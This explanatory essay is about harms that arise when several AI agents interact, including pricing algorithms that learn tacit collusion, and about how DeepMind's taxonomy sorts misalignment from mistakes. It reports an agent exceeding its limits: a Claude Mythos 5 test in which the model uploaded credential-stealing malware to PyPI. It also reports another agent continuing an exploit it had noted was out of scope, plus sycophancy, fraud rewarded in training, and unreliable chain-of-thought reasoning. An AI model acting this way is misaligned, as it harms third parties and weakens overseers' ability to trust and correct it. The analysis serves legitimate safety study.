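# Harmful collective outcomes that no individual AI agent knows about

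## How several AI agents can cause a harm that none of them has in view

An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions to achieve a goal or earn a reward. Some agents set prices for online shops, some trade shares, and newer ones shop on a person's behalf. When several agents act in the same environment, their actions can add up to a harm that none of them is pursuing or has any information about. For example, prices can settle above the competitive level, or a share price can collapse and recover within minutes. AI safety researchers treat such harms separately from the failures of a single system because inspecting each agent on its own may reveal nothing wrong.

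### The price of a book about flies

In an early case from April 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, also offered new copies. Profnath asked $1,730,045.91 for one. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's price as $2,198,177.95.

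*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how two sellers' prices for the same book changed as Eisen kept reloading its Amazon page. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen never saw either seller's program, but he worked out these two rules from the prices on the page, and they fit very closely.

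One full round therefore multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. Starting from $2,198,177.95, the price reaches roughly $2,788,233 after one round and $3,536,675 after two, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57 at the end of his second day. Ten rounds give about $23.7 million. Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April, according to CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), and the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on the last day. At this rate a price doubles about every three days. Nobody recorded the starting price, but from $35.54 it would have taken only six and a half weeks to reach the prices Eisen first saw.

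The price grew by a factor of 1.2684 each round, the product of profnath's multiplier (0.9983) and bordeebook's (about 1.2706), but neither program contained that number. Each rule is harmless against a seller who keeps a fixed price. If a rival copy stays at $50, profnath's rule sets a price of $49.92 and bordeebook's sets $63.53, and neither price changes after that. When both sellers react to each other, the direction of the price depends on both multipliers. Two sellers who both used 0.9983 would lower the price by about a third of a percent each round. If only one uses 0.9983, the price climbs as soon as the other's multiplier exceeds 1/0.9983, a markup of less than a fifth of one percent. Someone who read every line of profnath's code would learn that it slightly undercuts a competitor, but could not tell from this whether the price would rise or fall.

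Both rules also made commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to win an order, so it needed a margin to cover buying the book elsewhere. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Somebody had evidently intervened, but probably only to change the price, because the climb resumed. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book at $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN found it at $976.98 two days later.

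The head of a company that sells pricing software told CNN that a ceiling on each program's price would have prevented the spiral. He was right, because a ceiling stops prices from rising further even if neither program has any information that a spiral is happening. Preventing a collective harm doesn't require the agents to know about it, and can be much easier than making them aware of it.

### Four conditions

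The book price illustrates a class of harms that four conditions mark out:

1. The outcome is harmful.
2. Several agents produce it jointly, so that the actions of any one of them would not have been enough.
3. No agent intends it.
4. No agent represents it. To represent something is to carry information about it in a form that someone could read out of the system, whether or not the system can put it into words.

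The book case barely meets the condition of harm. There is no record of anyone paying the inflated prices, and the only damage was that a laboratory could not get a new copy at a reasonable price and two sellers had stock that nobody would buy. The condition on representation also needs some care, because Bordeebook's program did read profnath's price, which was more than $18 million on the last day. But by Eisen's reconstruction, neither program needed a growth rate, or any standard of value by which $18 million would be an unusual price for a book.

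Recent writing on AI safety supports the conditions on joint action and intention. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists "emergent harmful behavior" among the risks of multi-agent systems, in which several agents can affect one another. This behavior arises from interaction, and no individual agent was designed to produce it. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) says that agents can take part in harmful collective dynamics even when each is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers or users want. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns that the established properties of individual agents may not be enough to predict what a group of them will do. The condition on representation is stricter, because an agent can intend no harm and still have full information about a harm it is helping to cause.

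Harms that look similar may not meet all of the conditions. Suppose the managers of three cement companies secretly agree to raise their prices. Together they harm builders, but each manager intends the high price and keeps track of it.

A seller's program might misplace a decimal point and offer a $35.54 book for $3,554. Nobody intends that price, and the program doesn't flag it as wrong. But one program produced it alone, and checking that program would reveal the fault. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy drew this contrast when it discussed Eisen's discovery, saying that one absurd price might be a plain error but two from different sellers called for another explanation.

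A shared pasture is harder to classify. Each herder sees the grass thinning but keeps adding animals, since holding back alone only leaves more grass for the others. None of them wants a bare field, but they all foresee it, so the case fails the condition on representation. AI agents can end up in the same position. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) is about agents that overdraw a common energy supply, and it attributes the failure to the cumulative effect of many actions rather than to any single one. Whether such a case belongs with the book about flies depends on what the agents can see. An agent that receives a meter reading of the remaining supply has information about the depletion, but one that receives only its own allocation may not.

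An outcome can also meet every condition except harm. In *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, the bookseller Dan Gregory (2011) observed that competing programs mostly drive used book prices down, often to a penny plus shipping. No program has a one-penny market as its goal either, but readers have little reason to complain about it.

### Agents, rewards and two kinds of price

The word "agent" covers very different systems. The agents that companies now sell contain a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and can also write instructions for other software. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as a loop in which it plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, observes the result, and starts again. They add that self-driving cars, chess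 engines and rule-based automation run similar loops. By that standard, the repricing programs of 2011 just qualify as agents, since they made one observation, one multiplication and one action per round.

Calling something an agent does not settle whether it has a mind. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces outputs we would associate with planning if they came from a human. The word "knows" needs the same caution, which is why we ask what information a system carries before we ask what it knew.

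Profnath and bordeebook used fixed rules, but many later agents learn their rules from reward. A reward is a number that the system receives after it acts. For a pricing agent, this is usually the profit its own shop made in that period. The agent begins by trying prices more or less at random. After each one, it revises its estimate of how much reward that price brings in that situation, and over many thousands of rounds it comes to choose the prices with the highest estimates. Most methods also count later rewards, so the agent may choose a price that earns little now if it leads to higher rewards later. Nobody has to tell the agent which price is right or write a strategy for it. Buyers' losses affect the reward only when they change what buyers purchase.

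Economists judge whether prices are too high by comparing them with two reference points. Imagine two shops that sell similar downloads, which cost nothing to supply. Each shop sells 12 copies a day, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's price.

| Shop A's price | Shop B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $4.00 | $32.00 | $32.00 |
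| $5.00 | $4.00 | $30.00 | $36.00 |
| $6.00 | $6.00 | $36.00 | $36.00 |
| $4.50 | $6.00 | $40.50 | $27.00 |

The competitive price is $4. It is also called the Nash price, after the mathematician John Nash, because no seller can gain by changing its own price while the others keep theirs. If both shops charge $4, shop A would earn $2 a day less by moving to either $3 or $5. The monopoly price is $6, which a single owner of both shops would choose because it maximizes their joint profit.

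Two separate owners have trouble staying at $6 because Shop A can cut its price to $4.50, take some of B's customers and earn $40.50 until B reacts. If the shops compete every day, though, B can respond with its own cut, and A's later losses may outweigh its initial gain. Prices can then stay above the competitive level without any agreement or communication between the sellers, which economists call tacit collusion. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices. In the example, buyers pay 50% more at $6 than they would at $4 and a quarter of the sales disappear, but neither shop's profit figure includes the harm to buyers.

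### Agents of different owners in one market

In 2011, the two programs pricing the book about flies reacted to each other unnoticed until a curious biologist spotted the pattern. Such interactions are about to become common, and the agents involved are far more capable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. It lists "destabilising dynamics" among the sources of risk, meaning feedback loops between systems that adapt to one another. The two pricing programs are a small example. The paper also argues that groups of agents could develop dangerous goals or capabilities that "cannot be ascribed to any individual".

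In *Project Deal* (2026), a trial by the AI company Anthropic, copies of its model Claude bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human approved anything along the way. In parallel runs, the company secretly gave some people a weaker model. The same broken bicycle went for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is the midpoint. This was a small test among willing colleagues, and a poor bargain for one person is not a collective harm. But the result is evidence against assuming that owners will notice when something goes wrong in a market run by agents.

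By the end of 2026, shopping agents had reached the public. Meta introduced one named Muse in September and launched it in Britain on 24 November. Britain's competition and consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), said that similar products were likely to follow there within months. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that at the shops this fraud-prevention company serves, orders by AI agents in the five days to 30 November ran at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. Muse placed 53% of agent orders at these shops in the week to 29 November. This concentration matters because, as Reid and colleagues point out, every running copy of an agent shares the flaws in its design, so thousands of agents can make the same mistake at once.

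The multiple of 197 is so large partly because the base was small. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an analysis in which AI assistants account for less than 1% of visits to retailers' websites, and reports that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. Businesses are cautious too. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connect their agents to one another on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems "remains limited". Singapore's competition authority warned in November that AI systems could learn to coordinate prices with competitors, but did not claim that this had happened (Xinhua, *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers*, 2026).

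The case for attention now rests more on where the use of agents is heading than on harm already recorded. Reid and colleagues write that when agents operate across organisations, failures can arise between them that no single organisation's controls can reach. Bordeebook, for example, could have audited its own program every morning and found it working as designed.

Most analyses of AI failures focus on what was wrong with a single system. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AI safety, for example, distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by whether the AI system knew it was causing harm that its developer did not intend. Can this distinction classify a harm that several systems cause together when none of them has any information about it?

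## Sorting AI harms by what the system knew

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence. By this they mean AI that is at least as capable as all but the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They divide the ways AI can cause harm into four areas:

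- Misuse: a user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm that its developer does not want, for example by having it help with a cyberattack.
- Misalignment: the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer".
- Mistakes: a short series of outputs directly causes harm, and the AI system did not know that it would have harmful consequences its developer had not intended.
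- Structural risks: harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have been enough to prevent it.

The paper is about harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole. But it presents the four areas as applying to harm from AI in general, so it is fair to try them on smaller harms such as an overpriced book or a brief market crash.

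Researchers already grade AI behavior by a rule like the one that separates misalignment from mistakes. In one test in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), an AI system can use an override code that stops an emergency dispatch, which leaves a person to die. Under the grading instructions, using the code counts as harmful if the system understood that it would prevent the rescue, but not if the system thought it would confirm the dispatch, even though the result is the same.

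### When a system counts as knowing

Shah and colleagues recognize that "knowingly" needs explaining, and their more precise definition replaces it with a condition on what caused the behavior. Behavior is misaligned if it leads to harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the system's designers would not approve of. An intrinsic reason is a factor that contributes to an output and that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system, its training process or both. An extrinsic reason lies in the environment, and the system had no access to it.

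A reason counts as intrinsic if someone could train a probe to find it in the system, even if the system can't put it into words. A probe is a small separate program that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot registers how users feel about an essay they show it. She records its activations in thousands of conversations, half with users who like the essay and half with users who dislike it, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe can then sort conversations it wasn't trained on, the chatbot's activations contained the information, even if the chatbot denies having noticed anything.

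Shah and colleagues give a similar example, sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They count it as misalignment and cite an experiment in which a model's evaluation of an argument agreed with the user's stated view 80% of the time. One possible intrinsic reason for this agreement is that part of the model infers what the user feels and adjusts the evaluation to match.

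A successful probe, though, shows only that the information is present, not that it influenced the output, which it must have done to be a reason for the harm. A failed probe may mean only that the researcher looked in the wrong place. So it is much easier to show that a large model has a piece of information than that it lacks it. For a program as small as profnath's pricing rule, anyone with the code could check either.

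The paper's main example of an extrinsic reason is a joke about death. The joke would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the AI system. The system has no information about the funeral for a probe to find, so the joke is a mistake. An agent running a power grid makes a similar mistake if it causes an outage by overloading a transmission line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. If the maintenance record had been in a file the agent had opened, the reason for the outage would no longer lie wholly outside the system, even though the agent's actions and the damage would be the same.

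Shah and colleagues also imagine an AI system that designs a new compound on request, without foreseeing that the compound has destructive properties. They compare it to ice-nine, a fictional material from a Kurt Vonnegut novel. They attribute this harm to the environment and say that such cases would generally be mistakes. This case is less clear than the funeral, because a compound's properties follow from its structure, which the system knew, and a better chemist might have predicted them. What a system can predict "in principle" depends on how much calculation it is allowed, and the definition sets no limit.

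The compound also shows the limit of what the paper calls informed oversight. Under this approach, overseers can rule out misalignment if they know everything the AI system "knew" when it produced an output, and if they are always right when they endorse one. For example, an overseer can ask a system to describe the main side effects of its proposed plan. The system may answer honestly. If it decides to hide the side effects instead, that decision appears in its internal processing, where the overseer might find it. Asking about the compound would achieve nothing, because the system has no information about the danger to reveal or hide.

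### Causes that lie in the training

Including the training process makes the definition much broader. In one of the paper's scenarios, developers train an AI system to trade shares, giving it positive feedback when it makes money and negative feedback when they catch it trading on inside information. This feedback rewards undetected fraud. Training may therefore produce a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraudulent step. Shah and colleagues still class this as misalignment because the feedback is part of the cause.

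They say the same of systems that disproportionately reject loan applications from minority groups. The intrinsic reason is that part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. Nothing in the model has to represent that this is unfair or that the developer would object.

The loan example shows how the paper's two definitions of misalignment differ. A system needs information about a harm to cause it knowingly, but it only has to contain the cause to do harm for an intrinsic reason. A biased loan model contains the cause, but it may have no information about the people it harms beyond what is on their application forms. The choice of definition therefore matters most for simple systems, which can easily contain a cause of harm without any information about its effects.

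Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to flawed specifications, in which the reward or training data encourage something the designers don't want, and to unintended goals that fit the training data but lead to bad behavior in new situations. They regard both as properties of the AI system itself, so they conclude that, for any specific input, "examining the model is sufficient to assess misalignment". Assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks, they say, also requires looking at the setting in which people use the system.

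This is hard to reconcile with a definition that includes the training process, because a finished model does not contain its reward function. Someone who examined only the share-trading model might find a sincere belief that its trades were legal. They would also need the training records to learn how it acquired that belief.

### Short mistakes and three versions of structural risk

To separate mistakes from structural risks, Shah and colleagues require a mistake's sequence of outputs to be short enough that the wider social and technical context stays roughly constant while the system produces it. They don't specify a maximum time or number of outputs. In their present-day example, an AI system took a sarcastic comment for serious advice and, in a single answer, suggested adding glue to pizza so that the cheese would stick.

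The paper gives three different tests for structural risks. In the summary, the harm arises from dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent it. In the diagram beside the summary, the test is that "no single agent is at fault". In the later section on structural risks, the conditions are that no human or AI intends the harm and that its cause extends over a period long enough to give people, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it.

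These tests require different evidence. For the test in the summary, an investigator has to work out what would have happened if one person or system had been different. The test of fault requires a standard of proper conduct, and an agent may meet that standard even if changing its behavior would have prevented the harm. The test in the later section requires evidence about intentions and how long the cause was at work.

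The tests can give different results even for the paper's own examples. Shah and colleagues list as a structural risk the possibility that society's values become fixed because everyone relies on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions. Nobody need intend this and it would presumably take years, so it passes the test of intention and time. But changing that one assistant might be enough to prevent the harm, in which case the example fails the test in the summary. The tests can also give different results for a market crash that lasts minutes, because it leaves hardly any time to counteract it, however many agents take part.

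### Areas defined by their remedies

Shah and colleagues say their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For instance, a misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that define the model. This would be both misalignment and misuse, and Shah and colleagues would use the remedies for both.

The paper groups harms this way because each area calls for different remedies. Developers can limit misuse by blocking access to dangerous capabilities. They can address misalignment by improving oversight and training, and by monitoring the system in case these fail. Ordinary safety engineering can address mistakes. For these, the paper suggests making AI systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking each action before it takes effect, and introducing systems in stages. Structural risks often need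 new norms or institutions, which a single developer cannot create.

The paper then leaves mistakes and structural risks out of scope. It describes severe harm from mistakes as much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and structural risks as likely to need separate solutions. It mentions the problem of aligning many AI systems with many people at once, but classes most harms from such failures as primarily structural. A developer who followed the paper would therefore work hard on a harm classed as misalignment, but would find little guidance there on one classed as structural.

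The company's other documents have not made the definitions more precise. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the paper, it called the third area "accidents" instead of mistakes. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) lists misalignment, misuse and structural risks as routes to severe harm, but not mistakes. Its new glossary refers to models' "misaligned propensities" and does not make misalignment depend on what a model knows, although the framework still cites the 2025 paper when discussing safeguards. This is closer to the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which treats misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions, whatever the system knows.

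### Four things to know and three places to look

Anyone who says that an AI system knew about a harm should specify what it knew. The two shops that sell downloads can illustrate at least four possibilities. Their competitive price was $4, but suppose each shop's pricing agent has settled on $6.

| What shop A's agent might know | In this example | Information it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Its own act | Shop A charges $6 | Its own current price |
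| The joint outcome | Both shops charge $6, which is $2 above the competitive price | Both prices and a standard to compare them with |
| That the outcome is harmful | Buyers pay 50% more and a quarter of sales disappear | Some measure of buyers' losses |
| That the developer does not want it | The developer did not mean the agent to overcharge buyers | Some record of the developer's wishes |

An agent can have some of this information without the rest. An agent instructed never to overcharge buyers knows something about its developer's wishes, but it may not detect that it is overcharging them if it has no competitive price for comparison. Another agent might know all about the prices and the buyers' losses but not know whether its developer minds.

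Occasionally the evidence about the developer's wishes is direct. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) discusses a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the AI agents wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". It then noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and concluded that it should continue.

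More often it is unclear what the developer intended. Großmann points out that an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the person would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies the relevant intention beforehand, almost any harm can later be described as unintended. Großmann therefore wants to judge alignment against targets set in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what was knowable at the time. The same problem affects the DeepMind definition, which depends on what designers "would not endorse". The developer of shop A's agent may have told it only to maximise profit, without considering what would happen if a competitor's agent did the same.

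It also matters where in the system the knowledge is. The easiest place to look is the system's stated reasoning, which in a language model is called its chain of thought. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only a limited amount in a single step of computation, so for harder problems it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back in and continues from there. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, call this text a window into an AI's reasoning.

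Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns that a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its answer. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which is about agents that operate a computer for their users, separates goal-directed harm from general mistakes using stated reasoning, which it calls an "imperfect proxy". Newer models may also put less of their reasoning into words. Hashim cites a news report that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Simple pricing programs have no stated reasoning.

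Knowledge may also be in the system's internal state, the information it holds while it runs. In a neural network this includes the activations that a probe reads, and in a simple program it may be only a stored price. The third place is the training process, including its data, rewards and feedback. Evidence from these three places can conflict. For example, the share-trading system's stated reasoning might describe its trades as legitimate while the training records show that it earned rewards for undetected fraud.

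### A malicious package on the real internet

How a harm is sorted can depend on which part of the events one examines, as an incident from 2026 shows. During a test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 built a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. The code stole credentials there and gained access to further infrastructure.

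The model almost certainly knew that it was uploading the package, because it went to great lengths to do so. Only one agent was involved, so there was no joint outcome, and the corresponding question is whether the model knew that its code would run on real computers. Its stated reasoning suggests that it did not. According to Anthropic, the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although its environment contained clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

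Whether the model knew that the upload was harmful and against its developer's wishes depends on whether it took the computers to be real. A model that can write malware presumably also has the information that running it on strangers' computers is harmful and unwelcome, but this would not count against the upload if the model took the computers to be imaginary.

The model's internal state might differ from its written reasoning. Clear evidence that it was on the real internet may have left a trace in its activations even while it wrote that it was in a simulation, or the model may have discarded that evidence. Researchers can't tell which happened from the written reasoning alone, but a probe for whether the model registered that it was on the real internet could help.

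There is also evidence of a cause within the model. Anthropic, which calls the incident misalignment, attributes the behavior partly to the model's tendency to disregard or misinterpret signs that it was on the real internet, and partly to recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both in earlier assessments, which suggests a persistent disposition and not just an accident.

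Anthropic is right under the DeepMind paper's precise definition, because an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse contributed to the harm. A grader who applied the rule from *It's Just a Small Weapon* to the model's stated reasoning would probably disagree. The model wrote that nothing was real, which suggests that it misunderstood the situation rather than choosing to harm anyone.

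### Does the definition turn ignorance into knowledge?

This disagreement points to the objection that the DeepMind definition counts as knowledge much of what we would normally call ignorance. Few people would say that a clerk knowingly discriminates if she unconsciously favors applicants from her home town. Yet Shah and colleagues compare the information in an AI system to a person's unconscious biases and still count it as something the system knows. By this standard, even the share-trading system that sincerely believes it is honest is knowingly causing harm. The paper's diagram adds to the confusion by giving "The AI is an adversary" as the key driver of misalignment, an odd way to describe a loan model with a statistical bias.

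In a footnote, the paper describes its notion of knowledge as "very expansive" and explains that it uses the short definition, with the word "knowingly", for simplicity and brevity. That accounts for the wording, but informed oversight provides a better reason for the breadth. An overseer who wants to prevent a harm needs to find its cause, and it makes little difference whether the system is aware of that cause. A hidden bias and a deliberate lie both leave something to find in the system or its training, while a funeral that nobody mentioned leaves nothing there to find.

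The PyPI incident supports this reasoning. The usual remedies for a mistake are a more capable model or better information, but Claude Mythos 5 could already build and publish working malware and had clear evidence that the internet was real. More evidence of the same kind might not have helped, because part of the problem was that the model tended to disregard it.

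## How learning algorithms reach high prices, and what each one represents

It is hard to establish what Claude Mythos 5 knew when it uploaded its package, because nobody can simply read a large language model's weights to see what it has learned. A basic pricing algorithm is much easier to examine. Everything it has learned can fit in a table of a few thousand numbers, and a researcher can look up each one. Yet two such algorithms often learn to keep prices well above the competitive level, which can do real harm to buyers.

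### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers, each run by a learning agent. In each period, both agents set a price at the same time, customers respond, and each agent receives its own profit as a reward. Each unit costs $1 to supply. The paper uses no currency, so dollars are added here to make its numbers easier to follow.

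A standard formula in economics, called logit demand, determines how many customers each seller gets. It first gives each product an attraction, which falls as the price rises:

attraction = e^((2 − price) / 0.25)

The 2 is the product's quality. The 0.25 sets how readily customers switch, and a smaller number would make them more sensitive to price. A seller's share of potential customers is its attraction divided by the sum of both attractions plus 1, where the 1 stands for buying nothing. If both sellers charge $1.78, each has an attraction of 2.41, so each sells to 2.41 / (2.41 + 2.41 + 1), or 41%, of potential customers. The other 17% buy nothing.

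| Both sellers charge | Each seller's share of customers | Customers who buy nothing | Each seller's profit per potential customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive price) | 47% | 6% | 22.3 cents |
| $1.78 | 41% | 17% | 32.3 cents |
| $1.92 (monopoly price) | 36% | 27% | 33.7 cents |

As with the two download shops, the monopoly price is hard to sustain. If one seller cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.66, its profit rises from 33.7 to about 41 cents until the other seller reacts.

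The agents choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between $1.43 and $1.97. Each agent remembers only the two prices from the previous period. This pair is its state, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. The agents use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table with one estimate for every price in every state, or 3,375 estimates. Each is an estimate of the total profit the agent would earn from now on if it charged that price in that state and then always chose the price with the highest estimate.

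After each period, the agent revises a single estimate, the one for the price it has just charged in the state it was in:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this period + 0.95 × highest estimate in the next state)

The learning rate of 0.15 sets how far one experience can move an estimate. The discount factor of 0.95 makes a dollar in the next period worth 95 cents now.

Suppose both sellers charged $1.78 in the last period. The agent's estimate for charging $1.78 again is 6.46, the discounted value of earning 32.3 cents in every period from now on. Its estimate for cutting the price to $1.66 is slightly higher, at 6.48, so it makes the cut. The rival stays at $1.78, and the agent earns 35.2 cents, almost 3 cents more than before. The new state is that the agent last charged $1.66 and its rival $1.78. On earlier visits to this state, the rival soon lowered its own price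 and profits fell, so the agent's highest estimate for any price there is only 6.20. The new estimate for the cut is therefore 0.85 × 6.48 + 0.15 × (0.352 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.44, which is lower than before even though the cut raised the agent's profit that period. It is also below 6.46, so the next time both prices are $1.78, the agent will keep its price there.

The agents at first choose prices entirely at random, because an agent that always chose the price with the highest estimate would learn little about the others. The share of random choices then falls exponentially. At the settings Calvano and colleagues study most closely, about 14% of choices are still random after 500,000 periods and less than 2% after a million. A session ends when neither agent's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods in a row.

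### Why neither seller cuts its price

Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome with an index based on profit:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit index is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. Over 1,000 sessions at the main settings, the index averaged about 0.85. Across 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration fades, the average stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

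To find out why neither agent undercut the other, the researchers waited until prices had settled and then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The rival responded by cutting its own price, for example by about 13%, from $1.78 to roughly $1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first agent's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

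Calvano and colleagues interpret the agents' pricing as a scheme of reward and punishment. Each agent keeps its price high because a cut would start a brief price war, after which both would return to cooperation. The researchers don't count high prices alone as collusion, since agents might charge them only because they haven't found a better strategy.

Two of their findings favor this interpretation. Agents learned to charge close to the competitive price if they had no memory, and so could not punish a price cut, or if they counted only current profit, and so had no reason to fear punishment. The price war also looks deliberate. After a small forced cut, both agents cut further in the next period before prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues argue that prices merely drifting back to where they had settled would be unlikely to move further away first.

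### An audit with learning switched off

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested whether the agents actually had a rule for punishing rivals. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market for two million periods each, then froze the tables so that no agent could learn or experiment during the tests. Their index, which works like the 2020 one but uses prices instead of profits, averaged 0.67, corresponding to a price of about $1.78. Two sellers both charging that price would score about 0.87 on the profit index, so the study closely reproduced the original result.

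It also reproduced the price war. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. The researchers then forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, from about $1.78 to $1.51, even though there was no undercutting to punish and the increase had sent it some of the other agent's customers. Prices then recovered just as they had after an undercut.

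This happens because the tables are frozen. Each agent's price depends only on the last two prices, so each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, and prices must eventually reach a pair, or a cycle of pairs, that repeats forever. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, all 225 states led to the same final prices or cycle, so prices were bound to return there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had similarly found that every state led back to the long-run prices in 92% of sessions, but they saw this as evidence that the agents had learned to restart cooperation.

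When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers, prices still returned to their starting point in 70% of trials, taking about 14 periods. With trained pairs, prices returned in 99% of trials and took about five periods. Training made prices return more often and faster, but a high rate of return is weak evidence of a learned punishment because prices often return even when the tables have learned nothing.

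Another test paired each agent with an opponent that charged a high price as long as the agent did, but switched to the competitive price forever if the agent undercut it once. The best response to such an opponent is usually to keep charging the high price, but 77% of the agents undercut it within four periods and never went back to cooperating. This is evidence against the idea that the agents had learned a general lesson about retaliation. It doesn't rule out that they had learned something about their own partners, since this opponent was unlike any they had met in training.

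The table was large enough to represent a strategy that punishes undercutting. The researchers wrote two such strategies by hand in tables of the same size, and both worked as intended. One punished a rival until it stopped undercutting, and the other never stopped punishing it.

### Coordination that belongs to the pair

The audit's most important test matched agents with new partners. If each agent had learned a strategy for keeping prices high, two agents from different pairs should have been able to use it together. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made 2,000 random matches between agents that had not interacted before. The average index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a fall in price from about $1.78 to $1.53.

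Agents did no better with strangers whose original pairs had settled on the same price as their own, and the index in these matches was 0.138. Both agents had learned to charge that price when the other did, but they had learned different ways to get back to it. After an unfamiliar pair of prices, one agent's table might list $1.50 as its next price and its usual partner's $1.58, and the two would raise their prices together from there. A stranger's table might list $1.43 instead of $1.58, which would put both agents in a state they have seldom visited and have poor estimates for.

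In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had also paired agents that had not trained together, but they let the agents continue learning. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. They called the coordination "almost completely pair-specific". The two studies agree on this point, though they disagree about punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high price is a convention between the two agents, and that neither has a collusive strategy it could use with another partner.

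Someone who inspected all 3,375 numbers in one agent's table could therefore work out how that agent responds to any pair of prices, but would need the other agent's table to find out where prices would settle. Someone who read profnath's code would be in much the same position.

### Would cheating pay?

The strongest evidence for real punishment is that a brief undercut usually loses money. In the audit, a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92%) once the partner had reacted. On average, the cut raised immediate profit by 0.035 but reduced discounted later profits by 0.208.

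A seller could also cheat for longer, or choose its prices to exploit the way its partner reacts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held one agent's table fixed and calculated the other's best price in each of the 225 states. Charging these prices would have raised an agent's discounted profits by 17.5% on average. Both agents were already doing as well as they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

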